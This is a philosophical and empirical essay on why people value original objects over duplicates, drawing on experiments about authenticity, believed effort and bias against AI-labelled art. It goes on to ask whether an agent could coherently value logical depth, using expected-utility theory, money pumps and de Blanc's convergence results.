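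Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, makes a more general point against measuring value by amount. If the *Mona Lisa* burned, artists might restore the quantity of value in the world by painting even more impressive works, but they would not fully replace the loss. She attributes this to good qualities that nothing else can have again. Rarity alone would be a more problematic explanation. Bradford observes in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* that the idea that being unique makes a thing more valuable conflicts with the idea that we have some reason to promote whatever is good. If a stamp is valuable partly because there is only one, printing a second would produce more of a good thing while making it less valuable.

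### Is attachment to origins a mistake?

Some sceptics hold that an artwork has no worth beyond the experiences it gives us, a view that *Originality and Artistic Expression* describes as common. If they are right, a forgery that gives the same experience is just as good as the original.

Elliot replies with three stories about a wilderness lover called John. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through spectacular country. In the second, his captors lead him blindfolded into a forest of plastic trees. In the third, he walks through a real forest that engineers have replanted after strip-mining. John is delighted each time, but Elliot says John always gets less than he wants, because he wants the world to be a certain way as well as to enjoy it. A thief who secretly replaces a Vermeer with a perfect replica has likewise taken something from the owner, even if the owner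 never finds out.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks John wants only experiences, but a weaker one to a sceptic who thinks he should want only experiences. That sceptic may think John should get over his disappointment on learning the truth. But by the same standard, the sceptic must also accept that a man whose friends secretly despise him has lost nothing as long as they keep up the act.

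Matthes raises a different objection, that it is biased to prefer one object simply because it is that object, or because it has some history or other. He answers it by naming the value that the history serves, such as a connection with people whose lives matter to us. This answer justifies a visitor's attachment to Machu Picchu better than it justifies Cohen's attachment to his eraser. Cohen could fairly reply that he needs no general principle to be fond of his own things, provided he doesn't expect others to share the feeling.

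The mildest sceptics regard attachment to origins as a useful habit. On this view, copies have nearly always been worse than originals, so people who insisted on originals usually did better, and they kept insisting even in imaginary cases where the copy is perfect. Elliot and Goodman both partly support this view. Elliot remarks that undetectable fakes occur only in situations "dreamt up by philosophers", and Goodman recommends attention to origins partly because it trains the eye.

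The best answer is that explaining how an attitude arose doesn't show that it is mistaken. Parents' love for their children presumably also arose because it was useful. Grau adds that people can become convinced that a perfect duplicate of a friend is possible and still object just as much to swapping the friend for one, so their attachment doesn't seem to rest on believing that copies are inferior. His answer works better for friends than for manuscripts, because manuscripts can't mind being exchanged.

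## What do experiments show about how people value history?

If people preferred originals only because they had learned that copies are usually worse, young children should care little about the difference, since they know nothing of forgeries or the art market. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, studied children's preferences by showing them a fake "copying machine" made of two boxes. The experimenters put an object in one box, pretended to run the machine, and then revealed an identical object that they had secretly placed in the other box.

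In the first study, children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of children refused to let a machine copy the special object, and most of the others wanted the original back. The children may simply have doubted that a machine could reproduce the smell of an old blanket.

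This doubt applies less to the second study, because the objects in it didn't belong to the children. Children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy with no connection to her, but they showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. The Queen's ownership added nothing to the work of making the object, so the children were not responding to that work.

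Children of five or six also seem to think that copying a body doesn't copy all of its past. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the duplicate would have more of the hamster's physical properties than of its memories. This result is more relevant to Grau's duplicated friend than to goblets or manuscripts, which have no memories.

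Adults show a similar preference for objects with the right history. *Picasso Paintings, Moon Rocks, and Hand-Written Beatles Lyrics* (Frazier, Gelman and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of nearly 250 college students in Britain and the United States. The students rated authentic objects as more valuable than matched ordinary ones, and were more eager to keep and touch them. Because the survey covered many kinds of object, it is better evidence of how widespread the preference is than of why people have it.

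### Touch and the creative act

Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, asked why people want celebrities' old clothes. They compared three explanations: the object's associations, its resale price, and contagion, the belief that some trace of a person passes into the things they touch. People valued a sweater more if they heard that a celebrity they liked had worn it, and less if they heard that someone had since sterilised it. Resale price also mattered, but less than contagion.

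Sterilising a sweater doesn't change who owned it, and it adds an event to the sweater's past. If people simply wanted more history, sterilising it should not have put them off. But they may have been thinking of physical traces such as skin or sweat, which a perfect duplicate would also have. The experiment therefore shows that contact matters, but not how people would judge a duplicate.

Auction prices follow a similar pattern. The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to ‘Art’* describes Newman's analysis of sales of objects that had belonged to John F. Kennedy and Marilyn Monroe. Prices depended on how often buyers thought the famous person had used or touched the object. Unlike most laboratory participants, these buyers were spending their own money. But the objects a celebrity touched most often may also be the most personal or recognisable, and we can't separate these influences using the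 auction results.

For art, contact may be only part of the explanation. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which participants read about an original object and a duplicate. The experiments varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the circumstances in which the two were made. A British Psychological Society digest reports that people value an original artwork partly as a creative performance and partly because it came from a particular artist's hand.

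A second author who happens to write an identical page performs a creative act, but the first author never touches that page, so only one of these two reasons applies to it. Neither applies to a forgery. If collectors care about both performance and contact, they should rank the second author's page between the original and the forgery.

In practice, the effect of an artist's direct contact with a work is hard to separate from the effect of the time spent making it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people value an artwork more the longer the artist was in direct contact with it. But an artist who spends longer touching a canvas has usually spent longer working on it too.

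Contact doesn't explain every case either. *The Mind in the Object* reports studies that varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made, and whether a person or software had supplied its symbolic content. A link to human expression raised the value of symbolic objects, but not of functional or purely decorative ones, and neither touch nor scarcity nor creative performance could account for this. A handwritten page carries traces of its writer and also expresses something, but a sweater can carry traces of its owner without expressing anything, so the finding is compatible with the sweater experiment.

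A stunt by the graffiti artist Banksy shows how much a picture's price can depend on who painted it. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* recounts how a street vendor in New York offered original Banksy canvases to passers-by, who could see the pictures but weren't told who had painted them. The first sale took four hours, and the buyer bargained the price down to $30 each for two pictures worth at least $150,000 apiece on the art market. This wasn't a controlled experiment. People walking past a stall are not art collectors, and much of the price gap reflects resale value.

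### Does believed effort make a thing seem better?

Believed effort is the closest to logical depth of all the influences that psychologists have tested. The effort heuristic is the rule of thumb that things which took more work are better. In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave all participants the same poem, but told some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18 hours. They did the same with paintings, which had supposedly taken 4 or 26 hours. In both experiments, people who believed the work had taken longer rated it more highly. In a third experiment, which used pictures of medieval armour, believed effort affected ratings more when the quality was hard to judge.

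Both groups read the same text, so its logical depth can't explain the difference in ratings. Depth could track this kind of valuation only where people base their beliefs about effort on evidence in the object itself.

Ziano and colleagues (2023) later tried to repeat the experiments, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Their first attempt, with participants from the online platform MTurk, confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem. A revised poem experiment on another platform, Prolific, gave mixed results.

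A difference in design may explain this. In the painting experiment, each participant compared two pictures with different stated working times, whereas in the poem experiment each participant read one poem with one stated time. Eighteen hours means little to someone who doesn't know how long poems usually take. If this explanation is right, beliefs about effort mainly matter when people choose between things, as a museum does when deciding what to buy.

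More effort can even count against a work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied twenty drawings from a test of everyday creativity and found that people thought less of the drawings when told they had taken a lot of effort. Perhaps spending a long time on a simple drawing suggests a lack of talent. Whatever the reason, people evidently interpret effort in light of what they are judging, rather than just adding it to the value.

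Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) told participants about a product that one person had thought of and another had made, and asked how much ownership and pay each deserved. Participants gave more credit to the labourer than to the person with the idea, even when they had supplied the idea themselves, and legal professionals did the same. Perceived effort was a central reason. However, these judgments concern what a worker deserves and, like the philosophical theories of achievement, don't imply that the product itself is better.

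### The same work with a human or an AI label

Generative AI gives psychologists a convenient way to vary what people believe about a work's origin without changing the work. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments on creative writing between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a text labeled as written by either a person or AI. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

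*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with 27,491 participants in total. Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, but one experiment used award-winning stories by human writers, and labeling them as AI-generated lowered their ratings too. Participants were just as harsh when told that a person had written the story with AI as a tool.

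*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Labelling a picture as AI-made had a small negative effect on liking and emotional response (27 studies) and on the perception of basic features such as colour (six studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning (26 studies), which include how much skill and creativity viewers see in a picture. The results varied a good deal. According to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), the effect was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online.

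An AI label changes several beliefs at once. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a story may conclude that it took no effort, that no person stands behind it, or that its maker lacked skill. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests that the label may work partly by making readers think the text was "generated in seconds". *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 618 people who watch short videos. An AI label made viewers think less effort had gone into a video. A "human-made" label made no difference compared with no label, presumably because viewers already assumed that a person had made the video.

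To separate effort from authorship, researchers have to vary both. Bianchi and colleagues describe an experiment by Magni and colleagues that did this, telling participants both who had made a work and how much effort had gone into it. The ratings for creativity came out in this order:

1. Human, high effort
2. Human, low effort
3. AI, high effort
4. AI, low effort

Effort raised the rating for both people and AIs, but an AI that had worked hard still ranked below a person who had not. This is the most useful result for judging depth as a stand-in because it shows that believed authorship mattered more than believed work. The ratings measured creativity, though, and people might rank the same works differently if asked what they would pay.

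The two beliefs may also interact. Bianchi and colleagues report that, in a study by Bellaiche and colleagues, pictures that seemed to have taken great effort got higher ratings for liking and beauty when people thought a human had made them. Pictures that seemed to have taken little or moderate effort got higher ratings when people thought AI had made them.

Skill is harder to isolate. Raj and his colleagues had some participants read an article about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities before judging a story, but this did not reliably reduce the penalty. Doubts about what AI can do therefore don't seem to be the main cause. But the article described AI in general, so readers may not have credited the particular story with more skill.

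Raj and his colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. In every experiment that measured how authentic a text seemed, the AI penalty disappeared once they controlled for perceived authenticity. In some experiments, the same was true of perceived effort. These analyses can't establish which belief caused the penalty, because a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may then call it both lazy and inauthentic. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants and offers a further explanation, that people saw works with an AI label as less creative and so felt less awe.

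The results also depend on how preferences are measured. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) used rating scales with 250 people and a forced choice between two pictures with 102 others. The results conflicted, and the forced choice revealed a preference for human art that the ratings could miss. Similarly, in replications of the effort heuristic, the effect was more reliable when people compared two things.

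*Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that label experiments tell people who made a work, so they can't show how people form a belief about that when there is no label. That step matters to collectors. The penalty also may not last, because AI has become more capable and more familiar since the experiments by Raj and his colleagues ended in June 2024 and De Rooij's search for studies stopped that September.

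### Decompression time as an estimate of depth

These experiments all vary what people believe about a work, but not its depth. Testing depth itself would require measuring or at least estimating it, then comparing the result with human judgment. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) made what they believed was the first practical attempt to estimate depth.

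The researchers collected 56 pictures, including faces, handwriting, microprocessors, fractals, random dots and plain rectangles, and converted each to black and white at 600 by 600 pixels. They then compressed each picture as far as they could in PNG, an image format that loses no detail, and timed how long a computer took to unpack it. Other activity on the computer disturbs such short timings, so they averaged at least 30 runs. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program that outputs the image, and the unpacking time stands in for that program's running time.

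The method separated noise from organisation. Random dots ranked near the top by file size, as they would by Kolmogorov complexity, but close to the plain images by unpacking time. Images of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took the longest to unpack. Zenil and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two rankings, so unpacking time measured something that file size did not.

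They say that the ranking by time matches intuition, but they relied on their own intuition and did not ask independent raters. They also chose the pictures themselves and expected some of them to be complex because of their long histories. Fractals rank high even though a short program can draw one quickly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer history from the ranking.

The slowest picture took only 2.46 times as long to unpack as the fastest, roughly 0.16 seconds against 0.07, while the largest file was about 160 times the size of the smallest. A narrow range of times is expected of PNG because its unpacking program does a modest amount of work for each pixel, mostly copying repeated blocks and filling in pixels from their neighbours. In their tests on plain and random images, the time rose in proportion to the size of the image. PNG would unpack a picture in a fraction of a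 second however long the picture's history.

The million-bit string in the earlier table is twelve days deep at a significance level of 20. If it contains no repeated blocks, PNG compression can't reduce it to the 400-bit program that generates it. The PNG file would store nearly all of the million bits and unpack almost at once, as it would for a string of coin tosses.

Unpacking time is a weak upper limit on logical depth, and not generally the lower bound that Zenil and colleagues describe. For a blank image, a simple loop could be both shorter and faster than the PNG software. The compressed file and its unpacking software together form one program for the image, so the image can't be deeper than that program's running time at any significance level high enough to include the program. Nobody knows how high that level is, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program. At lower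 levels, the image could be far deeper.

The estimate also depends on how someone takes the picture. When Zenil and colleagues photographed one wall from several distances, the most distant view always took the longest to unpack and the closest took the least time, even though the wall's history was the same in every picture. They suggest using several compression programs and checking whether a slightly longer file would unpack faster. The second suggestion would bring the method closer to Bennett's definition, but neither would let it find the short, slow programs that make an object deep.

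Other researchers have applied algorithmic measures to human behaviour, but generally to study complexity rather than depth. For *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* (2017), Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues asked more than 3,400 people aged 4 to 91 to produce random-looking sequences, such as imaginary coin tosses. The estimated Kolmogorov complexity of the sequences was highest at around age 25. The study measured how well people imitate randomness and did not test what they value.

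A direct test would be to show people objects of different known depths, without telling them where the objects came from, and ask which they would rather keep. This test would probably fail for the deepest objects. The output of Bennett's diagonal algorithm looks like static to any observer without an immense amount of computing time, so nobody would pick it out as precious.

### Work, identity and culture

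Depth could at most stand in for the value people place on the work that went into an object. The experiments suggest that this effect is real but small and unreliable, and that it depends on who did the work. An object's connection to a particular person is a separate source of value, since the Queen did not make the goblet and the film star did not knit the sweater. No study measures what share of value comes from each source, and the experiments use scales too different for a fair comparison of effect sizes.

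Most of the evidence also comes from a few rich countries. Raj and his colleagues recruited Americans online, and the students in the 2009 survey of authentic objects were British or American. In a survey from Bangladesh, *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 72.9% of 70 respondents, mostly students, said they would pay more for human-made work. This agrees with the other findings on human authorship but is weak evidence. One question offered a choice between human work with visible effort and AI work without it, so we can't tell from the answers whether effort or authorship mattered.

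In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues found that Americans valued authentic objects linked to a particular person, such as an artwork or a celebrity's sweater, more than Indians did. The two groups valued an authentic dinosaur bone or moon rock about equally. Two countries are too few to support a general rule, but the result suggests that people's wish for contact with a famous individual varies more between cultures than their regard for things with a remarkable past.

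## Can an agent coherently want depth for its own sake?

Few people, if any, seem to want logical depth itself, but an agent with different preferences might. Depth would be a terminal value for an agent that chose the deeper of two worlds even when they differed in nothing else it cared about. Such an agent is coherent if its preferences fit together well enough to guide its choices. The usual test comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s set out axioms for choosing between lotteries. A lottery here is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. There are four axioms:

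- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result, and likewise for any other probability above zero.

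Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, so that the agent always chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility:

EU = Σ p_i u(o_i), where p_i is the probability of outcome o_i.

The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, not what they are about. Suppose an agent must choose among three strings that are 10^6, 10^9 and 10^15 steps deep, on a fixed computer and at a fixed significance level. Each string has exactly one depth, so a ranking by depth is complete and transitive, as is a ranking by number of zeros.

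Ranking strings by depth doesn't settle how the agent should gamble, because it could coherently have different utility functions that give the same ranking. If its utility equals depth, it will give up the middle string for slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of the deepest, even if it otherwise gets the shallowest. If its utility is the logarithm of depth, the three strings are worth 6, 9 and 15, and it will want better than a one-in-three chance for the same trade.

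Some ways of wanting depth violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. For example, an agent might always prefer more expected depth and use human comfort only to break ties. If world A has 11 units of depth, B has 10 units and comfortable people, and C has 10 units and uncomfortable people, the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity then requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. No such mixture exists, because any chance of A gives the mixture more expected depth than B, and with no chance of A the agent just gets C, which is worse than B. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* develops a theory for preferences like these by allowing infinite utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern exclude, so the agent can still have a consistent theory of choice.

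### Two strings that swap places

An agent that wants depth must first decide which depth it wants. Let A be the million-bit string from the earlier table of programs, which a 400-bit program produces in 10^15 steps and a 450-bit program produces in 10^9. Let B be another million-bit string, whose shortest program is 600 bits long and takes 10^12 steps, and suppose the only faster way to produce B is to print it outright.

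| String | Depth at s = 20 | Depth at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^15 | 10^9 |
| B | 10^12 | 10^12 |

A is a thousand times deeper than B at s = 20, but B is a thousand times deeper than A at s = 100. An agent that switched between the two levels could pay a dollar to exchange B for A and then another dollar to exchange A for B. It would then have its original string and two dollars less, a trap that economists call a money pump.

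The agent can avoid the trap by fixing one significance level. It could instead average over levels, but then the ranking depends on the weights. If it averages the exponents of the two depths with equal weights, A and B tie at 12, and any change in the weights puts one of them ahead.

A more cautious agent might prefer one string to another only if it is deeper at every level. It could not then rank A and B, so its preferences would violate completeness. Let A′ be a string slightly shallower than A at every level but still deeper than B at s = 20. The agent has no objection to trading A for B, or B for A′, but after both trades it holds a string it ranks below A. To avoid this, it has to remember that it once held A.

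Sophistication, the length of the rule in a string's best short description, has the same problem. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that changing the significance level by a constant number of bits can change a string's sophistication by almost the string's whole length.

The choice of computer can also reverse the ranking of two files by depth. Suppose one file records the growth of a million separate trees, each of which takes 10^6 steps to simulate, and another records a single calculation of 10^9 steps in which each step depends on the last. If neither has a shortcut, the tree file is deeper on a serial computer, at 10^12 steps, but shallower on a parallel one, at about 10^6.

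When Seth Lloyd asked Bennett whether a beer-can pull-tab was as complex as the civilisation that produced it, the answer depended partly on whether depth was measured on a serial or a parallel machine. The difference in depth between the civilisation and the pull-tab may be greater on a serial machine, because a parallel one can simulate all the likely by-products of making beer cans in no extra time.

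The choice of reference computer is arbitrary, like the choice of a unit of length, but it can change which of two files is deeper. Switching from feet to metres never changes which of two trees is taller. Choosing a reference computer arbitrarily is still enough to make an agent's preferences coherent, but the agent can't defend its ranking of the two files by appealing to depth alone.

The agent must also decide where an object ends. A manuscript might include its binding, the dust on its cover and the shelf beneath it. Since deep objects leave traces on their surroundings, the shelf may be nearly as deep as the manuscript. The agent could avoid drawing a boundary by treating the whole world as one object, but Bennett guessed that, because of these traces, "not much depth is ever destroyed". If so, burning a manuscript would hardly change the depth of the world, and an agent that cared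 only about that total would have little reason to prevent it.

An object's depth also depends on the starting point it is measured from. A bacterium's genome may be far deeper than a table of calculations that took a computer a week if both are measured from a blank start, as in Bennett's standard definition. But the genome is shallow relative to a world that already contains almost identical bacteria, and the table may then be the deeper of the two. Someone deciding which to save would probably prefer this relative measure to the standard one.

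### Choosing without knowing the depth

Since no algorithm computes depth, even an agent with a fixed definition has to work with estimates. A natural working estimate is the running time of the fastest known program within s bits of the shortest known one. Suppose an agent studies a new million-bit string at s = 20 and makes these discoveries in turn:

| Newly found program | Running time in steps | New estimate of depth |
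|---|---|---|
| Print program, 1,000,100 bits | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| 450 bits | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| 400 bits | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 410 bits | 10^7 | 10^7 |

The estimate rises when the agent finds a much shorter but slower program, and falls when it finds a fast program that is almost as short. The best proved lower bound, by contrast, can never fall, because no later discovery can overturn a proof. A proof that the string is at least 10^15 steps deep, for example, would already have ruled out the 410-bit program.

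An agent that chooses between strings by their proved lower bounds on depth favours whichever it has studied longest. Suppose it has proved that string X is at least 10^9 steps deep and string Y at least 10^6, but it expects next month's calculations to raise the bound for Y above 10^12. If it pays a fee to exchange Y for X today, it can already foresee paying another to change back.

The agent does better to assign probabilities to the possible depths. Say it values Y by the logarithm of its depth, and thinks Y has a 10% chance of being 10^12 steps deep and a 90% chance of being 10^6 steps deep. Y is then worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.6. Further study will move this figure up to 12 or down to 6, but the expected change is zero, because an agent that expects its estimate to rise should already have raised it.

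An ideal reasoner wouldn't need to assign probabilities to a string's depth, because depth is a mathematical fact. Real agents can't work out every such fact, just as a chess player can't always work out whether a position is a forced win. Depth adds a further difficulty, because no general method can prove that a page of static is shallow. An agent that deletes the page therefore has to accept a small chance of destroying something extraordinarily deep. Whether that chance should worry the agent depends on how deep the page could be.

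### Why expected depth is infinite

Suppose a sealed box contains a page with an unknown string on it. The agent gives each program p that might explain the string a probability of 2^(−|p|), as if a monkey had typed the program at random, so short programs are likelier explanations than long ones. The page could be so deep that even a small chance of such depth outweighs everything else.

One possible program is the general version of Bennett's diagonal algorithm, which outputs a string of any chosen depth. If the algorithm takes 3,000 bits, and another 200 specify the string's length and a depth of 10^(10^100), the chance that this program filled the box is 2^(−3,200), or about 10^(−963). Multiplying the depth by this chance barely lowers the depth's exponent, from 10^100 to 10^100 − 963.

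Another layer of exponents might take 10 more bits. The probability falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the depth rises to 10^(10^(10^100)). Each further layer adds more to the expected depth than the one before, so the expected depth is infinite.

The busy beaver numbers B(k), the largest that programs of at most k bits can print, give a general proof. The diagonal algorithm needs only k bits, plus a logarithmic amount and a constant c, to output a string about B(k) steps deep. If the string is long enough, it has this depth at whatever significance level the agent has chosen. Its contribution to the expected depth is at least roughly

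B(k) × 2^(−(k + 2 log k + c)).

Since B(k) eventually outgrows every computable function, including 2^(2k), infinitely many of these contributions are greater than one.

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a more general result. The agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, and these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. If the absolute value of the agent's utility always exceeds some unbounded computable function, the expected utility of any untried action fails to converge. Depth meets this condition because printing n bits takes at least n steps, so a string's depth is never less than its length.

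Experience doesn't help such an agent, because de Blanc's proof uses environments that match everything the agent has seen so far and then deliver enormous utility. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly. An agent that wants as much depth as possible would assign infinite expected depth to both burning a library and protecting it, so it could not choose between them by comparing expectations.

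An agent whose utility equals depth is coherent over all lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which are the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers. It becomes incoherent only when it considers lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. It then violates the continuity axiom, because a mixture with any chance of an infinitely valuable lottery is also infinitely valuable, and so can't be exactly as good as an ordinary manuscript.

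Taking the logarithm of depth removes only one layer of exponents, so the sum still grows without limit. The string that was 10^(10^100) steps deep now has a utility of 10^100 and contributes only about 10^(−863) to the sum, but the next string has a utility of 10^(10^100). De Blanc's theorem also applies, since the logarithm of depth is at least the logarithm of the string's length, which is unbounded and computable. Taking logarithms of logarithms fails for the same reason.

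An unbounded scale can escape the theorem if no unbounded computable function lies below it. De Blanc gives Kolmogorov complexity as an example, and depth on the busy beaver scale is another. Bédard describes a clock that helps show why. It runs all programs in parallel and, each time a program p halts, adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total. Once the first k binary digits of the total are final, the programs that have yet to halt have a combined probability of at most 2^(−k). Bédard shows that this happens by about time B(k), up to a logarithmic change in k. The chance of a depth beyond level k therefore falls roughly as 2^(−k), while the score rises only as k, so the expected score is finite. But all realistic physical histories fall near the bottom of this scale, so the agent would have almost no reason to prefer a genome to a rock.

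De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. For example, let L be the logarithm of depth and set

u = L / (L + 15).

The strings that are 10^6, 10^9 and 10^15 steps deep now score about 0.29, 0.38 and 0.50, and no string can reach 1. The ranking is the same as before. Expected utility always exists because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, although no algorithm can calculate it exactly.

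A bounded scale also prevents some reckless gambles. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann against unbounded utilities. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance, however small, some prize would be good enough that the agent would risk a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. An agent whose utility equalled depth would likewise stake a national library on one chance in 10^1,000 of getting a deep enough string. On the bounded scale, that chance is worth at most 10^(−1,000).

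This limit requires another arbitrary choice, the number 15 in the formula, which determines where the scale flattens and therefore which gambles the agent accepts. A string 10^1,000 steps deep already scores about 0.985, so the agent has little reason to look for anything deeper. The limit must also apply to the agent's total utility. If the agent adds up the scores of separate objects, and there could be any number of them, its expected utility becomes infinite again.

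Limiting the size of objects makes their expected depth finite, since there are only finitely many strings of, say, a million bits, but it doesn't make it very useful. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), Antunes, Souto and colleagues show that the shortest program for a string of n bits runs for no longer than the busy beaver number for slightly more than n bits. Even with this limit, the deepest strings would dominate the total, which nobody could calculate.

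Physics may impose a lower maximum depth. By Bennett's estimate, a system with N independent parts can't reach a state more than about 2^N steps deep. If the universe had 10^120 such parts, the limit would be 2^(10^120), and the expected depth of anything in it would be finite. But an agent can rely on this limit only if it is certain that the universe is finite. If it gives even one chance in a trillion to physical laws that allow unlimited memory, and its beliefs about such a universe favour short programs, expected depth is infinite again. Even an agent that was certain would base most decisions on extremely unlikely outcomes near the limit, unless it also valued depth on a bounded scale.

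### Preferring one past to another

A collector who wants the page that the author touched has to rank whole histories, from the distant past into the future, because a ranking of present states can't express her preference. Suppose she gives a utility of 1 to a history in which the original survives on her shelf, and 0 to one in which someone burned it last year and put a perfect duplicate in its place. A page that she thinks is 70% likely to be the original is then worth 0.7 to her, and her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

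De Blanc's 2009 paper assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. The collector's preference doesn't meet this assumption, because she wants the author's page, not the experience of believing she has it. De Blanc calls the assumption perhaps the paper's most philosophically questionable, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends but not about the people themselves. He thinks his argument might extend to some preferences like hers, but her utility is never more than 1, so its expectation exists anyway.

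Preferences over histories satisfy the axioms so easily that satisfying them proves very little. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, disputes the idea that any coherent AI system must pursue goals, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. We can give the history of everything an agent does a utility of 1 and every other history 0, which makes even a robot that twitches at random perfectly coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this point.

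Shah's construction shows that coherence alone doesn't make the collector's preference sensible, but it doesn't make her preference empty. Nobody can write down the robot's utility function without first knowing what the robot does, so we can't use it to predict anything. The collector can state her preference in advance, and from it we can predict that she will refuse to exchange the original for a duplicate, pay for reliable records, and lose interest in a page if she learns it is a forgery. She could also break her own rule, for instance by paying more for a page she knows is a duplicate.

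Suppose the collector pays $100 to exhibit her manuscript in the author's home town for a week because she wants the exhibition to be part of its history. Someone who looks only at present states may think she has fallen for a money pump, since she ends up with the same page and $100 less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example, in which an airline could boast of having money-pumped its passengers, but the passengers wouldn't be worried. A traveller who pays for several flights and ends up back at home wanted the trip.

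A dealer can exploit her only if a series of exchanges leaves her with a history she ranks below one she could have had. Stable preferences prevent this as long as she knows what she is buying, but a dealer who knows which page is the duplicate can still sell it to her as the original. An agent that wanted only depth would lose nothing in that sale, because both pages are equally deep. Being open to deception doesn't make her incoherent, though. Anyone who cares about something they can't check directly, such as whether a friend is sincere, takes the same risk.

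### Is it a mistake to care about sunk costs?

Economists have another objection to acting for the sake of the past. Suppose you buy a concert ticket on Friday, but on Saturday you would rather stay home. The money is gone either way, so on the usual view it gives you no reason to go. The author's months of work are also gone, whichever manuscript survives. If the collector keeps the original because of that work, she may seem to be making the same mistake.

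However, her choice affects which page will exist tomorrow, and she wants it to be the one the author wrote. She isn't trying to get the months back. Her preference is about the future, even though it concerns an object's relation to the past. By contrast, a concert-goer who sits miserably through the music gets nothing she wants except the feeling that she hasn't wasted her money.

An agent that wants depth can ignore how much work it has already done and count only the steps that remain. Suppose it has completed 10^14 steps of a calculation that needs 9 × 10^14 more. Someone else abandoned a different calculation halfway through, and finishing that one would produce an equally deep string in only 5 × 10^14 steps. If the agent wants one such string in as few further steps as possible, it should finish the other calculation.

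Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) goes further in defending actions taken for the sake of the past. Its central idea, according to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), is that what we do now can give past actions a "redemptive value" they would otherwise lack. Although we can't change what happened, we can change what it means, as the Prindle Institute (2022) puts it. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes Kelly's example of someone who doesn't want other people's sacrifices for a valuable cause to be in vain. That preference can give the person a reason to help complete the work.

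Kelly's argument explains why someone might publish a dead author's unfinished novel, but not why they should prefer the original manuscript to a duplicate. An editor could publish the same text from either one and keep the author's work from being wasted.

*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* defends the narrower position that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but that a past investment is not sunk while we can still change its significance. Significance here is roughly what the investment contributes to our excellence as agents who pursue goals over time. This could justify a novelist in finishing her own book. It gives a collector less reason to care about a stranger's work, since that work was never part of the collector's projects.

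A preference for redeeming the past can be coherent and still lead to terrible decisions. A general might send more soldiers into a hopeless battle so that those already killed won't have died in vain, and he can satisfy all four axioms in doing so. The axioms don't determine what matters, so to object we have to argue that the dead would gain too little, if anything, to justify the further deaths.

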